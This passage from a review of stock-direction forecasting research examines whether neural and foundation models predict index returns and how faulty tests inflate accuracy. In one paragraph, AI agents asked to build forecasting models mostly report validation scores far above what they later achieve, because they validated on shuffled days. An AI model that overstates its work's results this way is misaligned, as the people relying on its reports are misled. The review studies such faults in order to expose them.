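| Nasdaq, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The foundation models picked up part of the strongest signal. When 80% of moves repeated the previous direction, their five-minute forecasts had rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.29 with the outcomes, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the forecaster that was given the rule. They often failed because the reduction in squared error wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also favours the ridge regression, which, unlike the foundation models, was trained on the artificial pattern.

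At 30 minutes, the correlations for TiRex and Chronos-2 fell to about 0.03, while the forecaster given the rule reached 0.13 to 0.15. Some decline was inevitable because the planted pattern fades quickly. If all one-minute moves were the same size, the predictable part of the price change would equal about 1.4 moves over 5 minutes and 1.5 over 30. The noise grows with the square root of time, so the signal becomes weaker relative to it.

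These planted patterns are much stronger than one would expect in a real market. When moves repeated less than about 60% of the time, even the forecaster that knew the rule rarely passed the test. With equal-sized moves, a 60% chance of repetition gives a correlation of about 0.09 over five minutes, or an accuracy of about 53%. By this standard, the test could miss an edge larger than most that a next-day model might plausibly have.

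Upadhyay also calculated how much a trader might have earned by following each model's predicted direction at every opportunity in the blind data. A round trip cost 0.85 index points for the Nasdaq and 0.75 for the S&P 500. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for earnings per trade exceeded this cost for 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P 500 ones. The highest upper end was 13.1 points, for a Nasdaq combination. Because a profitable signal could still exist, Upadhyay concludes only that the study detected no forecasting skill.

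### Positive results for stocks, bonds and indices

Results for single stocks look more favourable at first. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, forecast daily returns over the next 20 trading days for Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta. They compared six foundation models with five kinds of network trained separately on each stock. Calculating returns in two ways gave two tasks per stock, and a foundation model had the smallest error in eight of the ten.

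Beating other networks is easier than beating a forecast of zero. Only two of the study's ten tests against the zero forecast showed a significant improvement: Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Alphabet, both with a p-value of 0.042. If the ten tests were independent and no model had any skill, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 40%. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin treat the two improvements as exploratory for this reason.

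The larger success is also hard to believe. Moirai's average error on Alphabet was 22.9% below that of the zero forecast. If returns were normally distributed, this would require an R² of about 40% and an accuracy of about 72%, but according to the paper, R² for daily stock returns is typically below 1%.

The reported figures also suggest that the models weren't all scored on the same days. For Apple, the zero forecast's average error works out to 1.01% from TimesFM's results but 1.21% from Chronos's, and the two would match if the days were the same. The rankings may therefore partly reflect which days each model had to predict.

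Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin consider their results consistent with a study of stocks in 94 countries by Rahimikia and colleagues. In that study, general-purpose foundation models did worse than standard methods, and pretraining on financial data closed much of the gap.

A small gain can also disappear in the next period. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) tested neural networks on bonds that investors can exchange for shares. In the second half of 2024, two networks had R² values of 0.45% and 0.48% relative to the no-change forecast. Neither gain was statistically significant, though gains of that size would be useful if they lasted. Both networks then did worse than the no-change forecast in each half of 2025, and the larger network's R² fell to −2.4% in the second half.

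The highest recent scores for next-day index direction are far above chance. *WaveFuse* (2026) reports an accuracy of 70.5% for Germany's DAX and 75.9% for the NYSE index, using a network that first filters noise from its inputs. By the arcsine formula, these scores require correlations of about 0.60 and 0.73 between forecasts and returns. Past prices would then explain between a third and a half of the variance in the next day's returns, far more than should remain predictable when traders compete to exploit such patterns.

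The trading results for the DAX are hard to reconcile with this accuracy. The strategy made money on only 46.6% of the days when it held a position. *WaVeFuse* attributes the difference to correct calls on moves too small to cover trading costs of 0.1%. But with a daily volatility of 1%, the index would rise by less than about 0.1% on only around one day in 25, so small moves are unlikely to explain the 24-percentage-point gap unless the model was much worse at predicting rises than falls. A result this far from the others needs confirmation on new data, with a check that the noise filter used only past prices.

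Simpler statistics suggest how much a network might learn from daily index prices. Portnaya reports a correlation of −0.081 between consecutive daily returns on SPY, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. If returns were normally distributed, predicting the opposite of the previous day's direction would be right 52.6% of the time. It was actually right less than 51% of the time, and the paper's test of direction alone wasn't significant (p = 0.11). The correlation must therefore come mostly from large moves, so a network could learn it and gain little accuracy.

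Portnaya found a significant relation between the directions of returns three days apart (p = 0.02). It may be real, but the ordinary correlation at the same interval was not significant, and testing more than one interval makes an isolated significant result more likely to appear by chance.

The main tests differ in what they predict and in what they count as chance, so their scores can't be ranked by accuracy alone:

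| Study | Target | Horizon | Test length | Accuracy or other result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Krauss | S&P 500 stocks against the median stock | Next day | 1992–2015 | 54.3% on the 20 stocks traded each day | 50% |
| Zhong and Enke | SPY | Next day | 377 days | 57.0–59.9% | 57.3–58.9% for smaller networks |
| Saidd | Four stock indices | Hourly steps, up to 4 or 24 hours ahead | About 4,500 windows per index | 49.9–50.9% | 50% |
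| Upadhyay, intraday | Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures | 5–120 minutes | 333 and 316 days | 0 of 160 combinations passed | No-change forecast |
| Upadhyay, daily | Nasdaq-100 futures | Next session | 349 sessions, then 119 | Rank correlation 0.116, then −0.008 | Zero correlation; profit from random directions |
| Upadhyay, daily | S&P 500 futures | Next session | 332 sessions, then 136 | Rank correlation 0.034, then 0.228 | Zero correlation; profit from random directions |
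| Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin | Five US stocks | Each of the next 20 days | About 200 days | 2 of 10 reported tests significant | Zero-return forecast |
| *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* | Chinese convertible bonds | Next day | 365 days | R² of −0.35% for the smaller network | No-change forecast |

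## How faulty tests produce high accuracy without skill

A faulty test can show 70% accuracy for a model that can't predict tomorrow's direction. Some faults score the model on something easier than the next day's move, and others let it use information from after the forecast. Running the whole procedure on a simulated random walk exposes many of these faults. Nothing in a random walk is predictable, so any score above the baseline must come from luck or from the test itself.

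### Price-level scores

A forecast of tomorrow's index level looks accurate even if it only copies today's level. Sitaula and Opitz measured this on their S&P 500 test period. The table gives each forecast's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The network figures are averages over 30 training runs, each from a different random start.

| Forecast | Error (index points) | Correlation with actual close |
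|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best simple recurrent network (an LSTM without gates) | 53.97 | 0.9972 |
| Best single-layer LSTM | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best multi-layer LSTM | 54.41 | 0.9971 |
| Best of five linear models | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Worst of five linear models | 55.19 | 0.9971 |

Sitaula and Opitz trained 720 networks in 24 designs, and no design had a lower average error than the no-change forecast. Averaging the forecasts of ten networks reduced the error to 53.90 for the LSTM and 53.71 for the simple network. Neither error differed significantly from that of the no-change forecast (p = 0.18 and 0.25).

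A correlation of 0.997 therefore requires no skill. Upadhyay found the same with index futures. Every foundation model's price forecasts had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with actual prices, and the no-change forecast had an even higher correlation.

Price errors also barely change when a model has a realistic signal. An information coefficient of 0.05 would lower the S&P 500 error only from 53.16 to about 53.09 points, while repeated runs of the same network usually varied by half a point or more. Small errors in the predicted level can also hide a signal. The index was nearly 3,000 points higher on average in the test period than in the training period, so an error of half a percent in the weight on today's close could explain the best linear model's whole shortfall. The audit shows that these models are no use for forecasting prices, but it doesn't report hit rates, so they might still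 have predicted direction slightly better than chance.

On a chart, the forecasts of a model that copies today's price look like the actual prices shifted one day to the right. An evaluator can detect this fault by subtracting today's price from each forecast and correlating the result with the actual price change.

### Smoothed prices and the best of many runs

Sitaula and Opitz describe two practices that make errors in price forecasts look smaller. Some researchers smooth the price series with a wavelet filter, which removes short-lived fluctuations, and then score their forecasts against the smoothed prices. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers the error by 10 to 20 points. Other researchers train a network many times and report only the best run, which lowers the error by another one to three points. In Sitaula and Opitz's own results, one of 180 runs of single-layer simple networks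 had an error of 52.99, just below that of the no-change forecast, although every design averaged above 56.

They estimate that the two practices together can make an actual error of about 55 points appear as 34. They don't report separate experiments for each practice, so these figures are approximate. But an error of 34 points against real prices would be implausible, because it would mean an R² of about 59% relative to the no-change forecast and, by the arcsine formula, an accuracy of about 78%.

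Smoothing has such a large effect because it mixes known prices into the price being predicted. Suppose a researcher replaces each close with the average of that day's close and the closes on either side of it. Tomorrow's smoothed price then includes today's close. If prices follow a random walk, the no-change forecast's error falls by a quarter, from 53 points to about 40.

Smoothing also makes the direction easier to predict. The change in the smoothed price from today to tomorrow is one third of the sum of three daily changes: today's, tomorrow's and the next day's. Today's change is already known and accounts for a third of the variance. Predicting that the smoothed price will move in the same direction as the actual price did today is therefore right 69.6% of the time, even if prices follow a random walk.

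Smoothing the inputs can reveal the answer itself. With the same three-day average,

tomorrow's close = 3 × today's smoothed price − today's close − yesterday's close.

A network that receives both the original and the smoothed prices could learn to calculate tomorrow's close exactly. Wavelet filters use more complicated weights, but the usual versions also combine prices from before and after each day. You can check a filter such as *WaveFuse*'s by deleting all prices after a given day and recalculating that day's inputs. If the inputs change, the original ones contained information from the future.

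### Predicting a move that has already begun

Chen's logistic regression correctly predicted whether SPY would close above the previous day's close on 71.09% of 800 days, but it used the opening price of the day it was predicting. Its only other inputs were the opening and closing prices of the previous two days. Chen states clearly that this is a same-day forecast, so the mistake is comparing the 71% with next-day scores.

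A random walk shows how much that opening price is worth. Let G be the overnight change, from yesterday's close to today's open, and D the change from today's open to today's close. Suppose prices follow a random walk, so that G and D are independent, and that both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Let w be the overnight share of the variance:

w = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(D)).

The correlation between G and the full change, G + D, is √w. A rule that simply predicts the direction of the overnight change therefore has

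accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√w)/π.

| Overnight share of variance (w) | Accuracy on a random walk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64.8% |
| 33% | 69.6% |
| 38% | 71.1% |
| 50% | 75.0% |

*another overnight return puzzle* (2012), a blog post, attributes two thirds of the risk in US stocks to trading hours, which leaves a third overnight. If risk here means variance, the overnight rule would be right 69.6% of the time. That is within one standard error (1.6 percentage points) of Chen's result, so the logistic regression may have learned little more than the direction of the overnight change.

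The estimate of w is rough because the post measures risk "by beta or volatility". If the post means that volatility is twice as large in trading hours as overnight, w is only 20% and the rule's accuracy is 64.8%. About six points of Chen's score would then need another explanation. Scoring the overnight rule on the same 800 days would show how much of Chen's score it can account for, but none of Chen's simple baselines uses the opening price.

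The decision-tree models were right on only 52.8% to 61.2% of days, so they probably did worse than the overnight rule. They predicted the closing price, and Chen then compared that prediction with the previous day's close. Ordinary decision trees can't predict a price above the highest one in their training data, which is a problem when the market reaches new highs. This may be why one of the models predicted a rise on only 25% of the days when the index rose.

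Chen also predicted whether today's high and low would be above yesterday's. The best tree-based model was right 69.5% of the time for the high and 68.2% for the low. The opening price sometimes determines these outcomes too. If the market opens above yesterday's high, today's high must also be above it.

A trader who acts after the open can't earn the overnight part of the move. A fairer test would score predictions of whether the close will be above the open. If prices followed a random walk, the overnight rule would be right only half the time on that test.

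Chen's other striking scores come from days when XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, predicted a large move:

| Predicted move of at least | Days | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 799 | 58.4% |
| 0.5% | 420 | 61.9% |
| 1.0% | 154 | 72.7% |
| 1.5% | 54 | 79.6% |
| 2.0% | 20 | 90.0% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 90.0% |
| 3.0% | 5 | 100% |
| 3.5% | 3 | 100% |

The 100% scores come from only five days, because the last three days are among the five in the row above. A model with a true accuracy of about 50% could get all five right. Chen reports the number of days for this reason and treats the high scores as descriptive.

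If prices followed a random walk, accuracy would also rise with the size of the move, because the market is less likely to reverse a large overnight change by the close than a small one. Suppose daily volatility is 1% and w is one third. The market then finishes above the previous day's close 73% of the time after opening 0.5% higher, and 89% of the time after opening 1% higher. If XGBoost's largest predictions tended to follow large overnight changes, the pattern in the table does not require forecasting skill.

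### Inputs that contain later information

Rescaling the inputs with averages and standard deviations from the full sample gives the model information from the test period, so Sitaula and Opitz calculate them from the training period alone.

The damage depends on the model. An ordinary linear regression with an intercept makes the same predictions whichever scale is used, because its coefficients adjust. The predictions of a neural network or a penalised regression may change. Scaling prices between the lowest and highest values in the full sample is riskier, because a low scaled value early in the sample shows that the index will later be much higher.

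Choosing inputs on the full sample can do more harm. Suppose a researcher has 100 useless indicators and 5,000 days of data, and reserves the last 1,000 days for testing. The researcher picks the indicator with the strongest correlation with next-day returns over all 5,000 days. By luck alone, that correlation will typically be about 0.04. On average it will be just as strong in the test period, because the researcher used those days to select the indicator. The indicator will then predict market direction in the test period with about 51.2% accuracy, similar to what a model with a weak but real signal might achieve. Choosing the indicator on the training data alone removes this effect.

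Economic data can leak into a test before their release date. A government agency publishes January's unemployment rate in February, so a model that predicts January returns must not use it. Sitaula and Opitz fill in monthly figures "within their reporting period", which suggests that their models received some figures before publication. Any such leak should have helped the models, so it doesn't weaken the finding that none of them beat the no-change forecast. The safe method is to date each figure by its release and use the value first published, since agencies often revise figures.

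Tests on single stocks can also suffer from survivorship bias. A researcher who tests a model on today's S&P 500 companies leaves out those that failed and includes some that joined the index because their prices had risen. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites a study of trading with language models in which much of the excess return disappeared after the researchers controlled for survivorship bias and look-ahead bias (leakage from the future).

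### Shuffled days and overlapping targets

Shuffling the days before splitting them into training and test sets is most harmful when the targets overlap. If the target is the return over the next 20 days, Monday's and Tuesday's targets share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so they have a correlation of 0.95 even on a random walk. A shuffled split often puts Monday in the training data and Tuesday in the test data. A model that matched Tuesday to Monday and repeated Monday's target would predict the right direction about 90% of the time without any forecasting skill.

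Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, saw this fault when they asked AI agents to build forecasting models. The agents received futures data with the names and dates hidden, and had to rank the contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. Each agent designed its own validation test and reported its model's score, which was the rank correlation between forecasts and returns across contracts on the same day. Bencsik and colleagues then compared that score with the model's score on later, unseen data.

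In 26 of the 28 runs that validated on randomly chosen days, the reported correlation was more than 0.2 above the one later achieved. Typical true scores were only about 0.11 to 0.13. In the 115 runs that validated on a later period, the reported and achieved correlations were almost identical, with three unexplained exceptions. Some agents noticed the leak and kept the validation days apart from neighbouring training days.

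A split by date still needs a gap between training and test data. Without one, the last 20-day targets in the training data extend into the test period. Bencsik and colleagues left out 41 trading days for a target whose outcome is known after 21 days.

Next-day returns don't overlap, so shuffling alone creates little false accuracy if each return is independent of the others. But shuffling can still hide drift, such as when the correlation between consecutive daily index returns changed sign in the 2000s. A shuffled split trains the model on days from before and after the change, so the test doesn't show how a model trained only on earlier days would perform.

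### Averaged prices

Some datasets record the average price over a week or month instead of the last price. In a chapter written with Stephen Snudden in *Essays in Empirical Macroeconomics and Finance*, McCarthy (2023) shows that the direction of these averages is predictable even when daily prices follow a random walk.

Suppose an index averaged 5,000 in June but ended the month at 5,100. If it stays at 5,100 throughout July, its monthly average will rise by 100 points even though the index itself doesn't rise during July. Predicting the higher average requires only the last price in June.

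The arithmetic is the same as for the overnight change. The change in the average has a known part, from June's average to June's last price, and an unknown part, from that price to July's average. For n days in each period, the known share of the variance on a random walk is

w = (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (4n² + 2).

Putting this into the formula for the overnight rule reproduces McCarthy's simulations closely:

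| Average over | Days | Known share (w) | Accuracy from formula | Accuracy in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 5 | 35% | 70.2% | 70% |
| A month | 21 | 46% | 73.9% | 74% |
| A quarter | 62 | 49% | 74.6% | 75% |

A significance test doesn't detect the fault. In simulations of monthly averages on a random walk, a standard test of directional accuracy falsely found skill every time, although it should have done so only 5% of the time. Measuring the change from the last daily price instead of the previous average fixes this. McCarthy proves that every forecast then has an expected accuracy of 50% on a random walk.

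The fault is common in research on exchange rates. McCarthy and Snudden surveyed 17 papers on the average value of a currency against several others and 12 on average rates between two currencies. All those that tested predictability against a no-change forecast used the previous average rather than the last price. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, compares the two no-change forecasts for 83 countries and finds that the last price gives substantially better forecasts for most of them. A model could therefore have beaten the baseline in those papers without any ability to predict exchange rates.

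### Correlations calculated within each day

Upadhyay found a measure that gives a useless rule a good score even when the target and inputs are correct. Kronos-small made twelve 30-minute forecasts a day for Nasdaq futures. The rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.188 when Upadhyay calculated it separately for each day and averaged the results, but −0.032 when he pooled the forecasts from all days.

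A simple rule that predicted the price would return to its average over the last 400 minutes scored even higher, with a within-day correlation of 0.348. When Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removed any pattern in direction, the rule still scored 0.331. Kronos-small's forecasts correlated at 0.857 with the rule's, so most of the model's apparent skill probably came from the same effect.

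The effect arises because a correlation compares each forecast with the day's average forecast, which depends on later prices. Suppose a rule makes two forecasts a day, and the higher one is always made at the lower price. If the price rises after the first forecast, the first forecast is the higher one because it was made at the lower price. That ranking is right unless the price rises even more after the second forecast. On a random walk with normal returns, the ranking is right on 75% of days. The rank correlation is +1 on those days and −1 on the others, so it averages +0.5.

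Upadhyay proves a general result for n forecasts a day. Let the forecast be −P, where P is the logarithm of the current price, and let the outcome be the next price change, with variance σ². The covariance within a day is

(average of forecast × outcome) − (average forecast × average outcome).

On a random walk, the first term has an expected value of zero. But each later price contains the earlier price changes that the rule was trying to predict. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of a later price and an earlier change, and each contributes −σ²/n² to the expected value of the second term. Subtracting that term gives

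expected covariance = σ²(n − 1)/(2n),

which is positive whenever there is more than one forecast a day.

Daily forecasts have the same problem if a researcher calculates the correlation within each month and averages the months. With 21 trading days in a month, the same rule would have a correlation of roughly 0.26 on a random walk. A rule that predicts a rise whenever the price is below its full-sample average has a similar advantage, because that average includes future prices. Over 1,000 days, the correlation between this rule's forecasts and the next day's return would be about 0.04.

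Upadhyay recommends either pooling the forecasts from all days or comparing different assets at the same time, and also repeating the calculation on returns with random signs. The fault doesn't affect the main measure in the original Kronos paper, which compares the predicted and actual path within each forecast. In Upadhyay's simulations, that measure averaged about zero on a random walk.

### Pretrained models that have seen the test period

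A language model's pretraining data may include text about the days on which a researcher tests it. Splitting the researcher's own data correctly doesn't help, because the leak would have happened during pretraining. A model that had memorized the direction of only one day in ten and guessed on the others would be right 55% of the time.

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by hiding the names of stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The language models could see only data derived from prices and trading volumes. One version of the test included the real stock codes and dates. Another used the same data but replaced the codes with invented labels and the dates with day numbers.

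In a preliminary check, one model recommended buying a stock as a "defensive blue-chip" when its inputs included the stock codes. It also justified buying the chip maker SMIC by citing a jump in the share price on 18 October, a date not in its inputs. With the codes hidden, it made no trade in any of the 25 cases.

But hiding the names changed the model's behaviour more than its returns. The table gives median returns for Step-3.5-Flash, the only model that Zhu and colleagues tested in every version. Nine of its ten test periods, each about 43 trading days long, began before its training data ended.

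| Information available | Real names and dates | Hidden names and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock labels only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A fixed table of candidates | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools for looking up market data | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The model clearly used information about the companies from its training, but this didn't make it profitable. Knowing that a company is a "liquor leader" doesn't show whether its shares will rise next month. Hiding names also removes some information that a trader could legitimately have used at the time, such as a company's industry, so a masked test may understate the model's ability.

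The masking seems to have worked. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the stock and date from the masked data. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and none got both the stock and the approximate date right more than 1.5% of the time.

Other tests suggest that memory can raise returns, by amounts that vary widely. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares language models trained only on text from before each test year with versions also trained on later text. The models scored news headlines to predict stock returns. Training on later text raised the DatedGPT portfolio's average return from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. Two other sets of models also improved, but a fourth, ChronoGPT, did not.

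Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, instead tried to suppress the memory while the model made its forecasts. They tested five language models on five very large companies. In the period covered by pretraining, the correction reduced one model's average return by 67.1%, the largest reduction of the five. For the three larger models, the correction barely changed results in 2025, after the pretraining period, which makes it more likely that the lost returns had come from memory rather than real forecasting ability.

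A model may memorise an outcome without using it in a forecast, so *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests separately for memorisation and for its effect on forecasts. Profits alone are a poor test of that effect, because the model in Zhu and colleagues' study used what it had memorised and still lost money.

Time-series foundation models take numbers as input instead of news, but their pretraining data may include the same price series or closely related ones. The models Upadhyay tested showed no sign of this. For example, Chronos's error on 30-minute Nasdaq returns was 1.086 times that of a no-change forecast before its training data ended and 1.084 times afterward. Testing only on days after a model's release is safer still, but it leaves very few days for a new model. Upadhyay had only 39 days of intraday data from after all the models were released.

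## How to tell a small edge from luck

A model that is right on 54% of days for one year has shown almost nothing. If a model only guesses, each day is a coin toss, and over n independent days its accuracy has a standard error of

0.5 / √n.

Over 252 trading days, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. Someone guessing at random would score 54% or more in about one year out of nine. The 95% confidence interval around an observed 54% runs from about 48% to 60%, so a model with that score could be useless or could be better than almost any in the tests above.

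### How many days a test needs

A good test rarely passes a useless model and usually passes a model with real skill. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of the first error and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting real skill. At the one-sided 5% level, the observed accuracy has to exceed 50% by 1.645 standard errors. For a model with true accuracy p to clear that threshold in 80% of tests, p has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above it. This gives

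√n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5).

| True accuracy | Days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 15,500 | 61 |
| 52% | 3,900 | 15 |
| 53% | 1,700 | 7 |
| 54% | 960 | 3.8 |
| 55% | 620 | 2.4 |

Halving a model's margin over 50% accuracy quadruples the number of days needed to distinguish its accuracy from luck. Confirming an accuracy of 51% would take most of the S&P 500's history since 1951, and the relation between past prices and returns would have to stay the same throughout.

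Significant results from short tests also overstate a model's skill. Over 252 days, a model needs an observed accuracy of at least 55.2% for its result to be significant. A model with a true accuracy of 52% reaches that threshold only 16% of the time, and when it does, its observed accuracy averages about 57%. If researchers publish only significant results, such models will appear to have an average edge over chance of about seven percentage points, although their true edge is two.

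Many of the significant results will also be false. Suppose one in ten of the models that researchers try has a true accuracy of 52% and the others are useless. In one-year tests, the skilled models that pass make up 1.6% of all models tried, and the useless ones that pass make up 4.5%. Only about a quarter of the significant results are real, even if nobody makes a mistake or hides a failure.

### Which test to use

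The right test depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is the accuracy above a fixed rate, such as 50%? | Binomial |
| Do the predictions contain any information about direction? | Pesaran–Timmermann |
| Is one model right more often than another on the same days? | McNemar |
| Are one model's forecast errors smaller than another's? | Diebold–Mariano |
| How uncertain is a result when the days are not independent? | Block bootstrap |

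The binomial test calculates how often a coin-flipper would get at least as many days right as the model. It is a weak test of skill for a model that mostly predicts "up", because such a model can beat 50% without any skill. *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 1992) instead compares the model's accuracy with what the same mix of "up" and "down" calls would achieve if the calls were unrelated to the outcomes.

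Consider a model with these results over 1,000 days:

| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted up | 440 | 360 | 800 |
| Predicted down | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The model was right on 440 + 100 = 540 days, or 54%. A binomial test against 50% gives a p-value of 0.006, which looks like strong evidence of skill.

For the Pesaran–Timmermann test, let y be the share of up days (0.54) and z the share of "up" predictions (0.80). Unrelated predictions would have an expected accuracy of

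p* = yz + (1 − y)(1 − z) = 0.432 + 0.092 = 52.4%.

The model therefore beat its proper baseline by only 1.6 points. The statistical library statsmodels gives the variance of this difference as v − w, where

v = p*(1 − p*)/n = 0.000249

w = [(2y − 1)² z(1 − z) + (2z − 1)² y(1 − y)]/n = 0.000090.

The square root of 0.000159 is 0.0126, so the test statistic is 0.016/0.0126 = 1.27. Under a standard normal distribution, the one-sided p-value is 0.10, which is weak evidence that the predictions contain information. If a model predicts "up" every day, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the test gives no result.

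A significant Pesaran–Timmermann result still wouldn't show that the model beats the always-up rule. McNemar's test makes that comparison by using only the days on which exactly one of the two was right. If n₁ is the number of days when only the model was right and n₂ the number when only the rule was right, the statistic is

χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂).

A model and the always-up rule differ only when the model predicts a fall. In the table, it did so on 200 days and was right on 100 of them, so χ² is zero. The model's results over the same 1,000 days have a p-value of 0.006 against a coin toss, but they are no evidence of an edge over the always-up rule.

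McNemar's test also shows how long it takes to confirm an edge over always predicting "up". If the model predicts a fall on a share d of days and its edge is e, the number of days needed for 80% power is approximately

n = 6.18 × d / e².

With d = 20% and an edge of one point, confirming the edge would take about 12,400 days, or 49 years. The model in the earlier example, with an information coefficient of 0.10 in a market that rises on 53.7% of days, predicts a fall on about 18% of days and has an edge of 0.76 points. Confirming that edge would take about 74 years.

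When a model forecasts the size of returns, researchers can compare its errors with those of the no-change forecast. They choose a loss, such as the squared error, subtract one forecast's loss from the other's each day, and divide the average difference by its standard error. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991) shows how to do this for many losses, including asymmetric ones, and for errors that are correlated over time or between the two forecasts. If the loss is 0 for a correct direction and 1 for a wrong one, and the days are independent, the test is nearly the same as McNemar's.

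All these comparisons depend on the test period the researcher chooses. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, Smetanina (2018) names this dependence and low power as the two main problems of tests on new data. She illustrates them with two versions of a standard volatility model that forecast IBM's daily variance from 2006 to 2016. Testing on the training data would avoid the loss of power, but overfitting would make the result misleading.

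### When days are not independent

The sample sizes above assume that each day adds new information. This is roughly true of next-day direction, because successive returns are nearly uncorrelated, but far from true of overlapping targets. Suppose a model predicts the direction over the next 20 trading days, makes a new prediction every day and rarely changes its call. Then 1,000 predictions contain about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the standard error is about 6 percentage points instead of 1.6.

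A block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a model's accuracy without assuming that days are independent. The researcher randomly draws blocks of consecutive days from the test period, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the original length. They recalculate the accuracy on this sample and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of these accuracies estimates the standard error. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence between days but leave fewer distinct blocks to draw from. Upadhyay used the stationary bootstrap, which varies the block length at random, and resampled whole trading days so that forecasts from the same day stayed together.

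Correlation between successive returns also affects Sharpe ratios. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for annualising a daily ratio that accounts for it. With a correlation of 0.05, the true annual ratio is about 5% lower than the usual estimate, which multiplies the daily ratio by √252. The paper's text gives the direction of the error the other way round, but the formula is clear. For most daily index strategies, this correction matters much less than the length of the test.

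Benhamou and colleagues note that when returns are independent, the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods is a t-statistic. The number of years needed to detect an edge with 80% power is therefore about 6.18 divided by the square of the true annual Sharpe ratio. That is about a year and a half for a ratio of 2, six years for a ratio of 1, and 25 years for a ratio of 0.5.

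### The best of many models

Most researchers test more than one model. If 100 coin-flippers each predict 500 days independently, the best will score about 55.6% on average. That is because the standard error over 500 days is 2.24 points, and the largest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean.

| Useless models tried | Expected best score over 252 days | Expected best score over 500 days |
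|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 60.2% | 57.2% |

Models trained on the same prices tend to make similar predictions, so luck raises the best score less than it would if the models were independent. If the 100 models' results had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the expected best score over 500 days would fall from 55.6% to 54.0%, which would still look useful to anyone who saw only the best model's score.

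Weinberg's S&P 500 ensemble, published in December 2025, shows how much this can matter. He trained five kinds of model on each of seven series, including the S&P 500, the VIX, gold and an index of small companies. The 35 models had an average accuracy of 50.43%. He kept the nine that scored above 52% and let the best seven vote on each day's direction. The vote was right on 60.14% of 286 test days.

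Whether this is evidence of skill depends on which days Weinberg used to choose the models, and he evidently chose them by their results on the same test days he used to score the vote. The paper refers to "validation accuracy", but it describes only a training period, the first 70% of the data, and a test period, the last 30%. Each of the nine scores equals a whole number of correct days, out of 291 for the four LSTMs, 286 for the two transformers and 296 for the other three models. These totals match the length of the test period, apart from small differences that the models' different input windows could explain. The paper also reports that three models passed a stricter 55% threshold, and exactly three of the listed scores are above 55%, which suggests that these scores were used to select the models.

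Weinberg's individual scores, which ranged from 44.06% to 57.04%, look like luck. Among 35 independent coin-flippers tested for the same length of time, we would expect about nine to score above 52%, the best to score about 56%, and the worst about 44%.

Voting then magnifies the effect of selection. The best seven of 35 coin-flippers would average about 54% accuracy on the days used to choose them. If their correct guesses were independent of one another, a majority vote of the seven would be right on about 58.6% of those days, but only half the time on new days.

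The predictions of Weinberg's selected models had an average correlation of 0.42, which makes voting less effective, so choosing seven of 35 probably doesn't explain the whole 60.14%. But he also compared several voting methods and three accuracy thresholds, apparently on the same test days, and the vote's score has a standard error of nearly three points. Some real skill is possible too, though the results can't separate it from these other causes. The paper's cleanest figure is the 51.2% accuracy of the vote of all 35 models, which required no selection.

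The reported significance is also doubtful. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 56.84% to 63.44% and attributes it to the Wilson method, but for 286 days that method gives about 54.4% to 65.6%. This wider interval includes the best single model's accuracy of 57.04%. The paper also reports that the vote was significantly better than that model by McNemar's test (p < 0.05), but the vote was right on only about nine more days. For that difference to be significant in a two-sided test, the vote and the model could have differed on at most 21 of the 286 days. Given the average correlation of 0.42 between the models, the vote and the best model probably differed on about 50 days, which gives a p-value of about 0.2.

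Weinberg acknowledges selection bias and the risk of overfitting through repeated experiments. He could have avoided most of the problem by reserving the last part of the training period for choosing the models, then scoring the chosen vote once on the test days.

### Testing the winner against all the models tried

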